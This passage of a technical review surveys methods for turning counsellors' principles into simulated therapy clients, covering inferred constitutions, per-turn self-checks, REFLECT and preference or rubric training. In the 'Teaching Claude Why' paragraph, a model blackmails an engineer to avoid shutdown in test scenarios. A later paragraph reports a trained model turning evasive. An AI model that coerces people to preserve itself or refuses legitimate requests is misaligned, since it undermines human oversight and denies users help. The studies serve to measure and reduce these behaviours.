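Experts can also leave the writing of rules to a model and simply judge replies. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start with preference labels on pairs of replies. Their method then looks for a short list of principles that would explain the choices:

1. A model looks at each pair and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
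2. Software groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. A model applies each remaining principle to the pairs. For each pair, it records which reply the principle favours, or that the principle isn't relevant.
5. Software discards principles that are rarely relevant or predict choices badly, and keeps those with the most correct predictions after subtracting the incorrect ones.

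Formally, the aim is to find the constitution *c*, with at most *n* principles, that maximises agreement(*p*ₒ, *p*ₘ(*c*)). Here *p*ₒ is the choices people made, and *p*ₘ(*c*) is the choices a model makes with *c* in its prompt. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match.

One test used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs of answers, each labelled by four people. GPT-4o already predicted these choices well without a constitution, which left little room for improvement, so the researchers reversed all the labels. The method then produced constitutions from 65 pairs, which raised GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed labels on 65 new pairs from 27% to 66%. This is encouraging for AI patients, because their creators often want behaviour that an assistant would avoid. But preferring the worse answer is a much simpler pattern than the behaviour of a client who resists advice until he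 trusts the counsellor.

The data came from general annotators and chatbot users, not experts in a field. Findeis and colleagues also produced three-principle constitutions for two individual chatbot users, based on 9 choices from one and 12 from the other. Each constitution fitted its own user's choices better than the other user's, but there were too few choices to test the constitutions on new ones.

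A bigger problem is that a principle can predict people's choices without being the reason for them. In two large datasets, the principle of selecting the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched about 57% of the choices it applied to. Presumably few people wanted overly long replies, and those who chose them may have liked something else that longer replies tended to contain. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well.

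This makes the method better suited to finding biases in a dataset than to writing instructions. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) improved the algorithm and then put the extracted constitutions in a model's prompt. This brought no clear gain on a test of instruction-following, although the evaluation was limited.

Inferring principles is easier when each example has a single correct answer, which is not the case for an AI patient's replies. In *Constitutional Experts*, Petridis, Wedin and colleagues (2024) had a model learn rules for tasks such as detecting hate speech. After each error, the model proposed adding, deleting or editing a single rule, and the researchers kept the versions that did best on separate examples. Across six tasks, the method beat the best earlier method of automatic prompt-writing by an average of 10.9% on F1, a score that penalises both missed cases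 and false alarms.

### Asking people for their reasons

The obvious way to avoid guessing at people's reasons is to ask for them. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a user who types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply says it doesn't speak that language and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other is longer and politely asks what "flurk" and "glooben" mean. Annotators preferred the second because they found the first dismissive and "a little snarky", but a model given only their choice might infer that people like detail.

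Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, uses two kinds of written input. One is the reasons that annotators gave for preferring a reply, taken from a dataset called HelpSteer2. The other comes from PRISM, a survey in which people described the principles they thought AI should follow in general. Neither group consisted of domain experts. The method has four steps:

1. A model rewrites each reason or statement of values as one or more general principles.
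2. Software groups similar principles.
3. A model summarises the most central principles in each group.
4. Software scores the summaries and keeps the best. For principles based on reasons, the score depends on how well they predict people's choices. For principles based on values, it depends on how closely the statements in the group resemble each other.

The final constitution had ten principles, five from each source. The researchers showed 51 people this constitution and one made by Inverse Constitutional AI, and 41 preferred the new one for their own use. Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time without seeing the full lists. They showed no clear preference on most measures, and the few differences favoured Inverse Constitutional AI. People seem to have cared more about the mix of principles than the quality of each one.

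But the comparison doesn't show that reasons made the difference. The Inverse Constitutional AI list came only from HelpSteer2 choices, and all ten of its principles concern helpfulness and style, such as "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer". The new list also drew on PRISM and included principles about bias and harmful information. Every response that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new list. A fairer test of reasons would compare two lists made from the same choices, one with the reasons and one without. Bell and colleagues also say their constitutions are only candidates, which the people affected should discuss and approve.

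PRISM was needed because any method based on people's reactions to a model can miss principles. People rarely comment on what the model already does well, or on dangers that seldom come up. For example, a counsellor might never write a rule against violent threats because her AI patient never makes any, and the omission would matter only if a new model did.

### Learning from comments experts have already made

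Some organisations already have experts' reasons on file, such as a clinical supervisor's comments on transcripts of trainees' sessions, and these might support principles. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for using comments like these. A model drafts a set of criteria from some of the comments, then uses the criteria to predict what the reviewer said about particular passages. Another model compares the predictions with the real comments, and the criteria are revised based on the errors. Each criterion must state when it applies and where it stops applying, and give some examples. These details tend to be lost when a criterion is derived from a single comment.

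On a scale from 0 to 10, predictions averaged 2.90 without criteria, 4.66 with the first draft and 4.93 after revision. But only two of the nine tasks used naturally occurring comments, and their gains were smaller, from 3.00 to 3.42 on research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 on essays. The other seven used model-written texts with comments constructed from existing grading criteria, so there were definite criteria to recover, whereas real supervisors may be less consistent.

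### A list of principles is not yet a decision

Inferred constitutions are less precise than they look, because much depends on the model that applies them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* tested this by applying the same list of principles in two ways. In one, a model read all the principles and chose between two replies. In the other, a model applied each principle separately, and the reply with the most votes won. Across three datasets and six models, the two procedures chose the same reply only 73% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The list didn't specify which principles took priority, so the model that read them all had to decide.

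Single principles were ambiguous too. When two different models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which reply it favoured about 73% of the time, compared with about 81% for repeated runs of the same model. Rewriting weak principles using counterexamples raised agreement between the two procedures to 78%, but accuracy in predicting people's choices rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%.

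These results may not carry over to an AI patient, because the experiments used general preference data and an AI patient writes replies rather than choosing between them. Still, an expert who is asked to approve an inferred list should see how it affects the model that will use it. If she only reads the list, she may approve a principle that the model applies differently than she expects.

### Choosing between the three approaches

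| | One expert | A group | Inferred from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert time | 60–90 minutes per AI patient in the Roleplay-doh study | About 90 minutes for each of two to four people, plus a facilitator | One judgement per example, or none if comments already exist, plus time to review the result |
| Coverage | One client in detail, but mostly the early part of a conversation | Several people's experience, limited by the example conversations | Patterns that recur in the data; rare events are likely to be missing |
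| Traceability | Each rule leads back to one person's comment on one reply | Saved versions show when a rule changed, but not necessarily who disagreed | Each principle leads back to a set of examples, but the reason may be a model's guess |

None of these studies compared the three approaches directly, and none inferred principles for an AI patient, so choosing an approach is partly guesswork. One expert is probably the best starting point for a patient based on a particular client. A group could then write the few rules that all the patients share. Inferring principles makes most sense for an organisation that already has hundreds of comments from its own experts, since reviewing a draft list takes much less time than writing one from scratch.

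The approaches can also be combined. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) has several models label the same items from a large collection of text and sends experts the ones on which the models disagree. The experts' decisions go into a written codebook that guides later labelling. For AI patients, two or three models could answer the same trainee messages under a draft constitution, and the counsellor would see only the messages where the replies differ most. This would save her time but miss any fault that all the models share, such as accepting advice too easily, so she should also see a few replies chosen at random.

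## Making a prompted model follow the principles

In the pilot of Roleplay-doh, Louie and colleagues prompted GPT-4 with the scenario, the principles and the conversation so far, and asked for the patient's next reply. About one in five replies was unsatisfactory, so they added a step in which the model checks its draft and rewrites it if necessary.

### How and why GPT-4 failed

The researchers measured the problem on four AI patients that pilot counsellors had created. Four of the researchers each talked to all four patients as the helper and rated every reply from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely") on how well it followed the principles and suited the conversation. Of the 276 replies, 55 (20%) scored 3 or lower. Conversations averaged 17 replies, so a trainee would see three or four poor replies per session.

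This is a rough estimate. Only one person rated each reply, and a middling score counted as a failure. The score covered both the principles and the conversation, so some of the 55 replies may have broken no principle. The raters weren't counsellors, but that matters less because anyone can judge whether a reply follows a written rule.

Louie and colleagues found three causes of failure, though they don't say how many failures each one explains. Some replies broke a principle because the list was long or because one principle combined several. For instance, one principle for a pilot patient required varied sentence lengths, complete thoughts, no ellipses, no figurative language, and text abbreviations where they sounded natural. Other replies followed the principles but sounded odd, such as one that began with "Hi" in the middle of a conversation. GPT-4 also sometimes applied a conditional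 principle at the wrong time. For example, a patient who was supposed to respond hesitantly to encouragement might hesitate when nobody had encouraged him.

Long lists of principles are hard to follow largely because small error rates on each principle add up. If a model follows each principle in 95% of its replies, and its errors are independent, it follows all of five principles in 77% of replies (0.95⁵) and all of ten in only 60%.

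In early tests, GPT-4 sometimes answered as an assistant when the prompt told it to be the patient. Louie and colleagues reduced this by rewording the prompt to ask GPT-4 to continue a conversation between a patient and a therapist.

### The two-stage check

The check runs on every turn, after GPT-4 has drafted a reply. In the first stage, the model turns the principles into questions:

1. It rewrites each principle as one or more yes/no questions, worded so that "yes" is always the right answer.
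2. It can add up to two general questions, such as whether the reply is relevant, and up to two about specific faults in the draft, such as a question from the therapist that the patient ignored. It mustn't assume anything about how the patient or therapist should behave. A rule that the patient should appreciate the therapist's help, for example, is not allowed.

In the second stage, the model applies the questions to the draft:

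3. It answers each question with "yes", "no" or "N/A" (not applicable) and gives its reasons.
4. If any answer is "no", it writes a new reply that should earn a "yes" on every question that applies. Otherwise the draft stands.

Louie and colleagues split the work into two stages because the model answered the questions less reliably when its input was long. Each turn therefore takes three calls to the model instead of one. The questions that come from the principles don't depend on the conversation, so a project team could write them once, have the counsellor check them, and reuse them on every turn.

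The instructions for rewriting a reply add rules beyond the counsellors' principles. The new reply can't merely paraphrase the old one, because in testing the model tended to return nearly the same faulty reply. It also shouldn't be wordier or more coherent than the principles require. Another instruction tells the patient to show emotions indirectly instead of naming them. Many counsellors wanted this, but the researchers wrote the rule and applied it to every counsellor's patient. It could conflict with what a counsellor wants, as with the pilot counsellor whose client was sometimes meant to share his insecurities openly. Anyone who copies these prompts should check for such rules and decide whether to keep them.

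### A compound and a conditional principle

Under one compound principle in the researchers' prompts, the patient should use short sentences and avoid terms like "anxious" or "depressed". The first stage splits this principle into two questions: does the reply use short sentences, and does it avoid those terms?

Suppose a trainee asks how the week has been, and the draft reply is "I've been anxious all week. My manager keeps messaging me. I can't concentrate." The answer to the first question is "yes" because the sentences are short, but the answer to the second is "no". A model judging the whole principle at once might have accepted the reply because it was half right. The model might rewrite the reply as "Not great. My manager messages me and my stomach drops."

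A conditional principle can be turned into a question that first checks whether the condition applies. For example, the principle that a lonely patient mustn't accept suggestions straight away becomes "Did the therapist make a suggestion? If so, does the patient hold back from accepting it?" If the trainee therapist suggests that the patient ring his mother and the draft has him agree to do it tonight, the answer is "no". In a revised draft, he might say that he wouldn't know how to start.

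If the trainee only asks how he spent the holidays, the answer should be "N/A". Without this option, the model might answer "no" because nobody had made a suggestion, then rewrite a good reply to make it more reluctant.

But the "N/A" option doesn't correct a draft that has already applied the principle at the wrong time. Suppose the trainee asks about the holidays and the client replies that he isn't sure it would help. The answer is still "N/A", so this question doesn't trigger a rewrite. The model can detect the error only if it has added a suitable question of its own, such as whether the reply answers the therapist's question. A more dependable fix would be to write a second question for each conditional principle, such as "If the therapist has not made a suggestion, is the reply free of doubts about one?"

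The first stage also doesn't split conditional principles further. A rule to answer briefly and change the subject when someone offers advice would remain one question, so a reply that did only one of the two might pass.

### What the check achieved

Louie and colleagues compared five versions of the system. The first was plain GPT-4, and the second used the full check. The third used the check without rewriting the principles as questions, and the fourth used it without the added questions. The fifth used a single prompt to have the model evaluate its draft against the principles and rewrite it if necessary.

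They tested these versions on 40 turns from the main study that showed one of the three known faults, and on 50 turns chosen at random. Three expert counsellors ranked the replies without a fixed order and could rank replies as tied. Their majority vote decided each comparison. The table compares the full check with plain GPT-4.

| | 40 selected error cases | 50 random turns |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the principles | better 35%, worse 5% | better 14%, worse 4% |
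| Consistent with the scenario and conversation | better 35%, worse 10% | better 15%, worse 2% |
| Overall ranking | better 30%, worse 15% | better 18%, worse 4% |
| Awkward replies, without and with the check | 15% and 2.5% | none in either |
| Rater agreement on following the principles (Krippendorff's alpha, full check) | 0.21 | 0.23 |

The paper's abstract reports "30% improvements in response quality and principle following". That matches the margin for following principles on the selected error cases (35% minus 5%), but the margin on random turns was 10 percentage points. The random turns better indicate what a trainee would notice, since most of GPT-4's replies were already acceptable.

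In 34 of the 50 random turns, all five versions gave the same reply, and the researchers counted these as ties without showing them to the counsellors, which left 16 to judge. The full check won seven of these on following the principles, lost two and tied seven. If the check made no difference, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur by chance about 18% of the time. For the error cases, where the check won 14 and lost two, the figure is about 0.4%. So there is good evidence that the check can repair known faults, but only weak evidence of how much it improves an ordinary conversation.

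The simple version mostly tied with plain GPT-4, even on the error cases, which suggests that the questions add something beyond a general instruction to check the reply. *RefineBench* (2025) found a similar contrast on 1,000 hard problems from 11 fields. When models tried to improve their answers without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 1.8 percentage points and most others failed to improve consistently. When told specifically what was wrong, the larger models got nearly everything right within five rounds. A list of questions points a model to what it should check, but the model still has to find its own mistakes, so the questions probably help more than no guidance and less than specific feedback.

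It is harder to say which part of the check matters most, because the versions differed by only a few awkward replies. Louie and colleagues credit the added questions with removing awkward replies, since six of the 40 replies were awkward without them and only one was with the full check. But the simple version also lacked the added questions, and only three of its replies were awkward.

Agreement between the counsellors was low, at 0.21 on the error cases and 0.23 on the random turns. It was above 0.6 for the simple version, probably because most of those replies were the same as plain GPT-4's. The counsellors seem to have disagreed most about the replies that the full check had changed. They sometimes preferred a reply that followed the principles less closely. One counsellor ranked a reply third on principles but wrote that "it feels like the most realistic response in this scenario".

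### How later projects changed the check

Later projects used altered versions of the check, so their results aren't always good evidence of how well the original works. In CARE-Bench, Wang and colleagues repeat the rewriting until the reply satisfies every applicable principle. This should catch more failures than a single rewrite, but it could loop endlessly if two principles conflict, so it would help to limit the number of attempts.

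The version in PatientHub, an open-source collection of patient simulators, departs further from the original. According to PatientHub's *RoleplayDoh* page, the software picks one principle at random on each turn and checks the draft against only that one. One of the supplied lists includes a principle to be concise and another to give more detailed examples, so the simulated patient could be terse in one reply and expansive in the next. By default, the software also combines the counsellors' principles with characters from a different simulator. A poor result from this version therefore wouldn't show that Roleplay-doh's own check is poor.

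Some projects can discard bad replies instead of repairing them. *Doctor-R1* (2025) trained a model to question patients by having it practice on simulated ones. Fixed rules and a second model checked each finished dialogue for faults, such as a patient who revealed everything at once, and the researchers discarded 13.82% of the dialogues. This is a sensible way to clean up training data, but it doesn't help a student in a live session, who has already read the bad reply.

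### Ψ-Doh

In *PatientHub*, Sabour, Ng and Huang (2026) describe the software and use it to build a patient simulator called Ψ-Doh. They started from PATIENT-Ψ, an earlier simulator that plays clients from structured summaries of their beliefs and coping habits. They added self-checking and rewriting on each turn, as in Roleplay-doh, and a running estimate of how much the client trusts the therapist. The client's openness depends on that estimate.

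Both simulators ran on GPT-4o and played 50 clients with each of two simulated therapists. One practised ordinary cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts. The other was deliberately cold and dismissive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the conversations from 1 to 5.

| | Ordinary therapist: PATIENT-Ψ | Ordinary therapist: Ψ-Doh | Dismissive therapist: PATIENT-Ψ | Dismissive therapist: Ψ-Doh |
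|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate resistance | 2.44 | 3.22 | 2.88 | 3.28 |
| Useful feedback for a trainee | 3.14 | 3.46 | 2.70 | 3.30 |
| Naturalness | 3.04 | 3.66 | 3.94 | 2.96 |
| Emotional depth | 3.28 | 3.20 | 3.22 | 2.96 |
| Average reply length (tokens) | 86.0 | 53.0 | 80.5 | 30.5 |
| Cost per session | $0.05 | $0.15 | $0.08 | $0.15 |

Ψ-Doh's clients resisted more and gave shorter replies, which many counsellors would want, but they seemed much less natural with the dismissive therapist. Each session also cost three times as much with the ordinary therapist and nearly twice as much with the dismissive one. Fifteen cents is still cheap for a practice session, so the price would matter mainly to someone running thousands.

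Sabour and colleagues describe the results as "behavioral differences rather than improvements". Their caution is justified, because only another model judged realism. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the self-check from that of the trust estimate, which could explain the extra resistance on its own. None of the scores measured principle adherence, so the experiment doesn't show whether the self-check makes a model follow an expert's rules.

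### REFLECT

More direct evidence comes from assistants. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar check on lists of 10 and 12 principles. The model drafts a reply with the full list in its prompt, then scores the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any score is below 3, the model writes a critique and a revised reply in a single call.

The researchers deliberately chose principles that models hadn't been trained to follow, such as including a historical parallel from a non-Western context. GPT-4.1 scored the replies on each principle, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a violation. On the 12-principle list, the violation rate fell from 47.3% to 13.3% for Claude Haiku 3.5, from 7.7% to 3.5% for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 4.0% to 2.9% for Mistral 7B. All three models also improved on the other list.

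The average scores understated this improvement: GPT-4.1 mini's rose only from 4.55 to 4.65 on the 12-principle list, even though its violations fell by more than half. The violation rate is probably the more useful measure for an AI patient, because one suddenly cheerful, cooperative reply can spoil an otherwise good session.

Unlike Roleplay-doh, REFLECT has no "N/A" option, so a model can end up applying a principle where it doesn't fit. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to cause psychological harm through online harassment. The model declines and writes about empathy instead, then gives itself 1 out of 5 for gentle humour and revises the reply to compare an online troll to a dinner guest who insists on juggling knives. The check worked as designed, but the reply would have been better without the humour. An AI patient could easily make the same mistake, for example by working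 a scheduled moment of sarcasm into a reply about a bereavement.

The check also increased GPT-4.1 mini's token use, by a factor of 5.0 with the 12 unusual principles and 3.7 with a standard list of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. There was little to fix on the standard list, where the model broke the principles in only 0.27% of cases without the check and 0.20% with it. A more elaborate method with further rounds of criticism used at least 28 times as many tokens as the original, and its violation rate was about twice the original. These rates represent only a handful of replies, so the increase may be due to chance.

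### Training a model to reflect

The same group later trained five models to carry out the check themselves (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*). The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They first learned the format from examples: a draft, an assessment, a decision to keep or revise, and a final reply. They were then trained with reinforcement learning, in which a judge rewarded revisions that improved on the draft. The judge also penalised drafts worse than the untrained model's, so a model couldn't succeed by writing a bad draft and then fixing it.

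Each training example came with 8 to 15 principles drawn at random from a pool of 125. This was meant to teach the models to follow a list, so that a deployer could write new principles in the prompt without retraining the model. On 16 principles unseen in training, the judge preferred the trained models' replies to those of the untrained model with the same prompt in 82.5–94.7% of comparisons. The trained models also beat untrained models that followed a prompted version of the check, in 66.8–86.9% of comparisons.

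The advantage over the prompted check is less certain than these numbers suggest. The trained models revised over 90% of their drafts, while some untrained models revised far fewer. In cases where both revised, the win rates ranged from 55.0% to 82.9%, and for two of the five models the difference could have been due to chance. The judge agreed with the majority of human raters in only 47–61% of comparisons with the prompted check, depending on the subject area. But the human raters preferred the trained model in 75% of these comparisons, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is unclear.

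Reply length is a bigger concern for an AI patient. The trained models' final replies were about twice as long as those from the prompted check, and many counsellors wanted their AI patients to say less. Bell and colleagues note that the extra length can be useful when an assistant explains a refusal, and that a stronger penalty during training would reduce it. None of the experiments involved playing a person, so a project would have to test the approach with AI patients before relying on it.

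### Does a current model still need the check?

Newer models follow instructions better than GPT-4 did, but they still have trouble following many at once. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models on 1 to 12 constraints at once. Once there were seven constraints, the strongest model satisfied all of them less than half the time, and 12 of the 15 models dropped below half with three or fewer. *ComplexIF* (2026) tested 14 models in longer conversations, and the best one met every constraint in fewer than half of the tasks that software could verify.

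These results may overstate the problem for AI patients. Both benchmarks are designed to be difficult, and many of their constraints concern exact format, whereas a counsellor's principles describe a manner that usually suits the client. *LIFT* (2026) also found that constraints elsewhere in a document only mildly affected the leading models, while smaller models continued to get worse.

The benefit of extra steps seems to shrink as models improve. In the *Reflect* experiments, the check raised the average score of the smallest GPT-4.1 model by 0.51 and that of the largest by only 0.07. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) tested a different step, in which a model tidies a long list of instructions before the list is used. This helped weak models a lot but made no difference to strong ones or made them slightly worse.

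An extra checking step sometimes spoils a good reply. Let *p* be the share of drafts that fail, *r* the share of failures that the check repairs, and *s* the share of good drafts that it spoils. The check improves the replies overall only if *p* × *r* > (1 − *p*) × *s*. Suppose it repairs half the failures and spoils 2% of the good drafts. At GPT-4's failure rate of 20%, it would fix 10 replies in every 100 and spoil about 1.6. At a failure rate of 2%, it would fix one and spoil about two. The break-even failure rate is just under 4%.

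None of these studies tested the Roleplay-doh check on the strongest models of late 2026. My guess would be worth little to someone with a particular model and list of principles, and a test takes only a few hours:

1. Write about 30 trainee messages. For each conditional principle, include some messages that should trigger it and some that shouldn't.
2. Collect at least 100 replies from the plain prompt, using these messages and a few full conversations.
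3. Mark each principle as followed, broken, not applicable, or applied at the wrong time. This doesn't require a counsellor.
4. If the failures concentrate on one principle, split it or reword it. If they are spread across a long list, try repeating the list at the end of the prompt. In *Instruction Capacity* (2026), repeating an instruction there often brought compliance back to 90–100%.
5. If too many replies still fail, add the check and compare both versions on randomly chosen turns. A counsellor should judge which reply is more realistic without knowing which version produced it.

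The acceptable failure rate depends on the length of a session. If each session has 17 replies, 58% of sessions would contain at least one bad reply at a 5% failure rate, and 16% would at a 1% rate. If 100 replies contain no failures, the true rate is probably below 3%.

A short trial conversation can't establish that a prompted model follows its principles reliably. For the psychotherapy course, Louie and colleagues chose a voice version of GPT-4o because it followed role instructions consistently, and they refined each simulated patient after voice conversations of 5 to 10 minutes. Such conversations are good for noticing a flat voice or an obvious fault, but a fault that affects 5% of replies would be absent from nearly half of conversations with 15 replies. Having the model check each draft reply is also less attractive with speech, because the patient can't start talking until the check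 is finished, and a trainee may take the delay for a meaningful silence.

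## Training a model on expert principles

Training can teach a model to follow a principle that isn't in its prompt by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. A trained AI patient can answer a trainee immediately because it has no draft to check. The training can use corrected replies, choices between two replies, or scores on a list of criteria.

The lonely client who mustn't accept suggestions straight away shows how these methods differ. Suppose a trainee asks the client whether he has thought of ringing his mother, and the untrained model, playing the client, replies, "Good idea, I'll ring her tonight." The example is hypothetical because most published work of this kind is about training assistants, not simulated clients.

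### Correcting replies

Bai and colleagues began Constitutional AI this way. Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Specific Constitutional AI*, later did the same for a mental health chatbot. For the lonely client, the steps would be:

1. Collect many conversations that end just after a trainee makes a suggestion, and some in which nobody makes one.
2. Have the model write the client's next reply.
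3. Show the model its reply and the principle, and ask for a critique. Here, the client agreed too quickly.
4. Ask for a new reply that fixes the fault, such as "I don't know. We haven't spoken since November."
5. Fine-tune the model on the conversations and the new replies, leaving out the principle and the critique.

The client should then hesitate without being instructed to. A counsellor can read the new replies before step 5 and correct any that her client wouldn't have given, so this is probably the easiest method for an expert to supervise.

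The rewriting in step 4 deserves the most care. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. They then tested the model in fictional scenarios where it faced a dilemma itself, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to prevent its shutdown. Before this training, it misbehaved in 22% of tests. Training on advice that Claude had rewritten to fit Anthropic's constitution cut the rate to about 1%, but training without the final rewriting only cut it to 19%.

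### Choosing between replies

A model can also learn from comparisons. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, describe a procedure with five steps, adapted here to the lonely client:

1. Write or generate many trainee messages that should bring the principle into play.
2. Have a model produce two replies to each message.
3. Show a second model the conversation, one principle and both replies, and ask which reply is better. Its probabilities become the label, for instance 0.9 for the hesitant client and 0.1 for the one who rings his mother.
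4. Train a preference model on these labels, so that it can give any single reply a score.
5. Use reinforcement learning to make the AI patient produce replies that score highly.

The two replies in step 2 have to differ in the behaviour being trained. If the client accepts the suggestion in both, labelling one as better can't train him to hesitate. Kundu and colleagues generated the pairs with a partly trained assistant because its replies varied more. They also wrote four principles for each trait they wanted to discourage and picked one at random for each comparison, since earlier work had found that this made the preference model more robust. A counsellor could likewise word each rule in several ways.

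Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate preference model and trains on the pairs themselves. For a conversation *x*, a preferred reply *y*₁ and a worse reply *y*₂, training minimises

−log σ( β [ log( π(*y*₁|*x*) / π₀(*y*₁|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*₂|*x*) / π₀(*y*₂|*x*) ) ] )

Here π is the probability of a reply under the model being trained, and π₀ is its probability under the starting model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains more probability than the worse one. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) used a set of counselling principles to build 36,000 pairs for training models to act as therapists.

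### Scoring one criterion at a time

Some researchers skip comparisons and turn each requirement into a yes/no criterion. A list of such criteria is a rubric. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on medical and scientific questions roughly as follows:

1. Write criteria for each question and give each a weight.
2. Have the model produce 16 replies to the same question.
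3. Have a judge model mark each reply on each criterion, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
4. Combine the marks into a reward between 0 and 1.
5. Use reinforcement learning to make the replies with above-average rewards more likely.

With *k* criteria, weights *w*ⱼ and marks *c*ⱼ, the reward is *r* = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ. Suppose the lonely client's replies are marked on three criteria: he doesn't accept a suggestion straight away (weight 1.0), he uses at most three sentences (0.7), and he avoids clinical terms (0.3). The reply in which he agrees to ring his mother tonight fails only the first, so it scores (0.7 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.5 for being short and plain. The hesitant reply scores 1. With ten minor criteria, the bad reply would get nearly full marks.

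Conditional principles need a second criterion. If the trainee made no suggestion, all 16 replies pass the first criterion, so it doesn't affect which replies score above average. The reward then doesn't discourage the client from doubting suggestions that nobody made. Adding a criterion that the client expresses such doubts only after a suggestion would fix this.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark from 1 to 10. This produced slightly better models and removes the need to choose weights. But a single mark doesn't show which criterion a reply failed, and an expert would want to know that when the training goes wrong.

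Narrow questions can also make a judge model more accurate. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) had two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settle four safety rules for chatbots, one of which requires a crisis resource, such as a helpline number, when a user is in crisis. Given this rule, a Llama 3.3 judge called for a crisis resource in 55 of 65 replies that already contained one. When the researchers asked the same model only whether the reply contained a recognised resource, it answered yes for 54 of those 55. They checked finished replies and did not train a model, but a judge with this fault would penalise a model in training for following the rule.

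### When training is worth the trouble

Training makes most sense when the principles have stopped changing and many people will use the model. A prompted model processes its principles again on every turn, and may also check every draft against them, so its costs rise with each session. A trained model avoids most of this extra processing, and a small one can run on a clinic's own computers. It also stays the same until someone retrains it, whereas a company can update or withdraw a model that a project rents.

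Another common reason to train is that rules at the start of a prompt may lose influence as a conversation grows. The evidence that trained models do better in long conversations is weak. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations, but it doesn't compare them with a model that had the same rules in its prompt.

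The main drawback is slow revision. A counsellor who changes a rule has to wait for new examples and another training run, and someone has to check that nothing else has got worse. The computing can be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on about 320 prompts with expert-curated criteria, and the judge cost about $12. The model's average score on 81 other prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The researchers also used those 81 prompts to pick the best version, so the true gain is probably smaller.

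More training isn't always better. The average training score in *Autorubric* peaked in the third of five passes through the data and then declined. Kundu and colleagues' model became evasive after about 250 steps, they suspect because its preference model had learned only from principles, with no examples of helpfulness. An AI patient trained only to resist could similarly end up refusing everything. Saving several versions during training and having the counsellor talk to more than one would be sensible.

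Faults are also harder to trace. If a trained client never warms to the trainee, the cause could be a bad principle, bad examples, a judge that misread the principle, or too much training. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a trained model follows any specific principle in its constitution.

When a model is trained on expert principles, nobody can trace its decisions to particular rules as clearly as they can with a separate filter. The researchers kept the clinicians' safety rules outside the model, as a filter on its replies, so they could trace each verdict to a named rule and up to 16 facts about the conversation. After one revision, the filter blocked 16.0% of replies to 500 borderline health questions, up from 6.0%. They found that the new rules accounted for a net 6 of the 50 extra blocks and that the rest came from rewording the factual questions about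 the conversation.

A team can therefore start with a prompt and revise it until the counsellor is satisfied. They can then train the model on the replies she approved and test it on the messages it had trouble answering.

### Eeyore, a model trained to simulate depression

Liu, Brie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Eeyore* that prompting can't fully overcome a general model's tendency to be positive and supportive. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to play people with depression, and mental health experts contributed at several points.

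| Stage | What the researchers did | What the experts did |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Selected 3,042 conversations from 5,618 in public sources, including Reddit threads and transcripts of counselling videos. GPT-4o extracted a profile of the distressed person from each. | Six experts checked about 20 extracted traits in each of three conversations. They accepted 85.2% as accurate. |
| Profile | Set out demographics, situation, symptoms and patterns of thought. | Ten experts talked to an early version. They approved 80% of the profile's attributes, and their comments led to three removals and four additions, such as the severity of suicidal thoughts. |
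| Fine-tuning | Trained Llama 3.1 8B to produce the distressed person's side of each conversation, with the profile in the prompt. | No direct part, though the revised profiles reflect their comments. |
| First round of DPO | Trained on 1,933 pairs that models generated and GPT-4o checked. | None. |
| Second round of DPO | Trained on 250 pairs labelled by experts. | Ten experts chose the reply closer to a real depressed person with that profile. |

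After fine-tuning, the average reply already matched 96.0% of the attributes in its profile, though only 31.7% of replies matched every one. Two replies to the same prompt were therefore usually too similar to be of much use in the first round of DPO, a problem that any project with a decent model will face. The researchers generated the worse reply from an altered profile, in which they had changed 30% of the attributes, for example from severe to mild insomnia. They kept a pair only if the worse reply fitted its profile less well but was still something the model might plausibly say under the original one, which left 1,933 of 4,778 pairs.

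For the evaluation, 15 counsellors and advanced psychology students talked to Eeyore and to two prompted GPT-4o systems, PATIENT-Ψ and Roleplay-doh. On a 5-point scale, Eeyore averaged higher than both on all five measures, though some differences were not statistically significant. Its lead was largest in avoiding replies that sound like an AI and in expressing emotion subtly. An automated interviewer gave the three systems nearly equal scores for symptom severity (4.29 for Eeyore, 4.28 for PATIENT-Ψ and 4.22 for Roleplay-doh).

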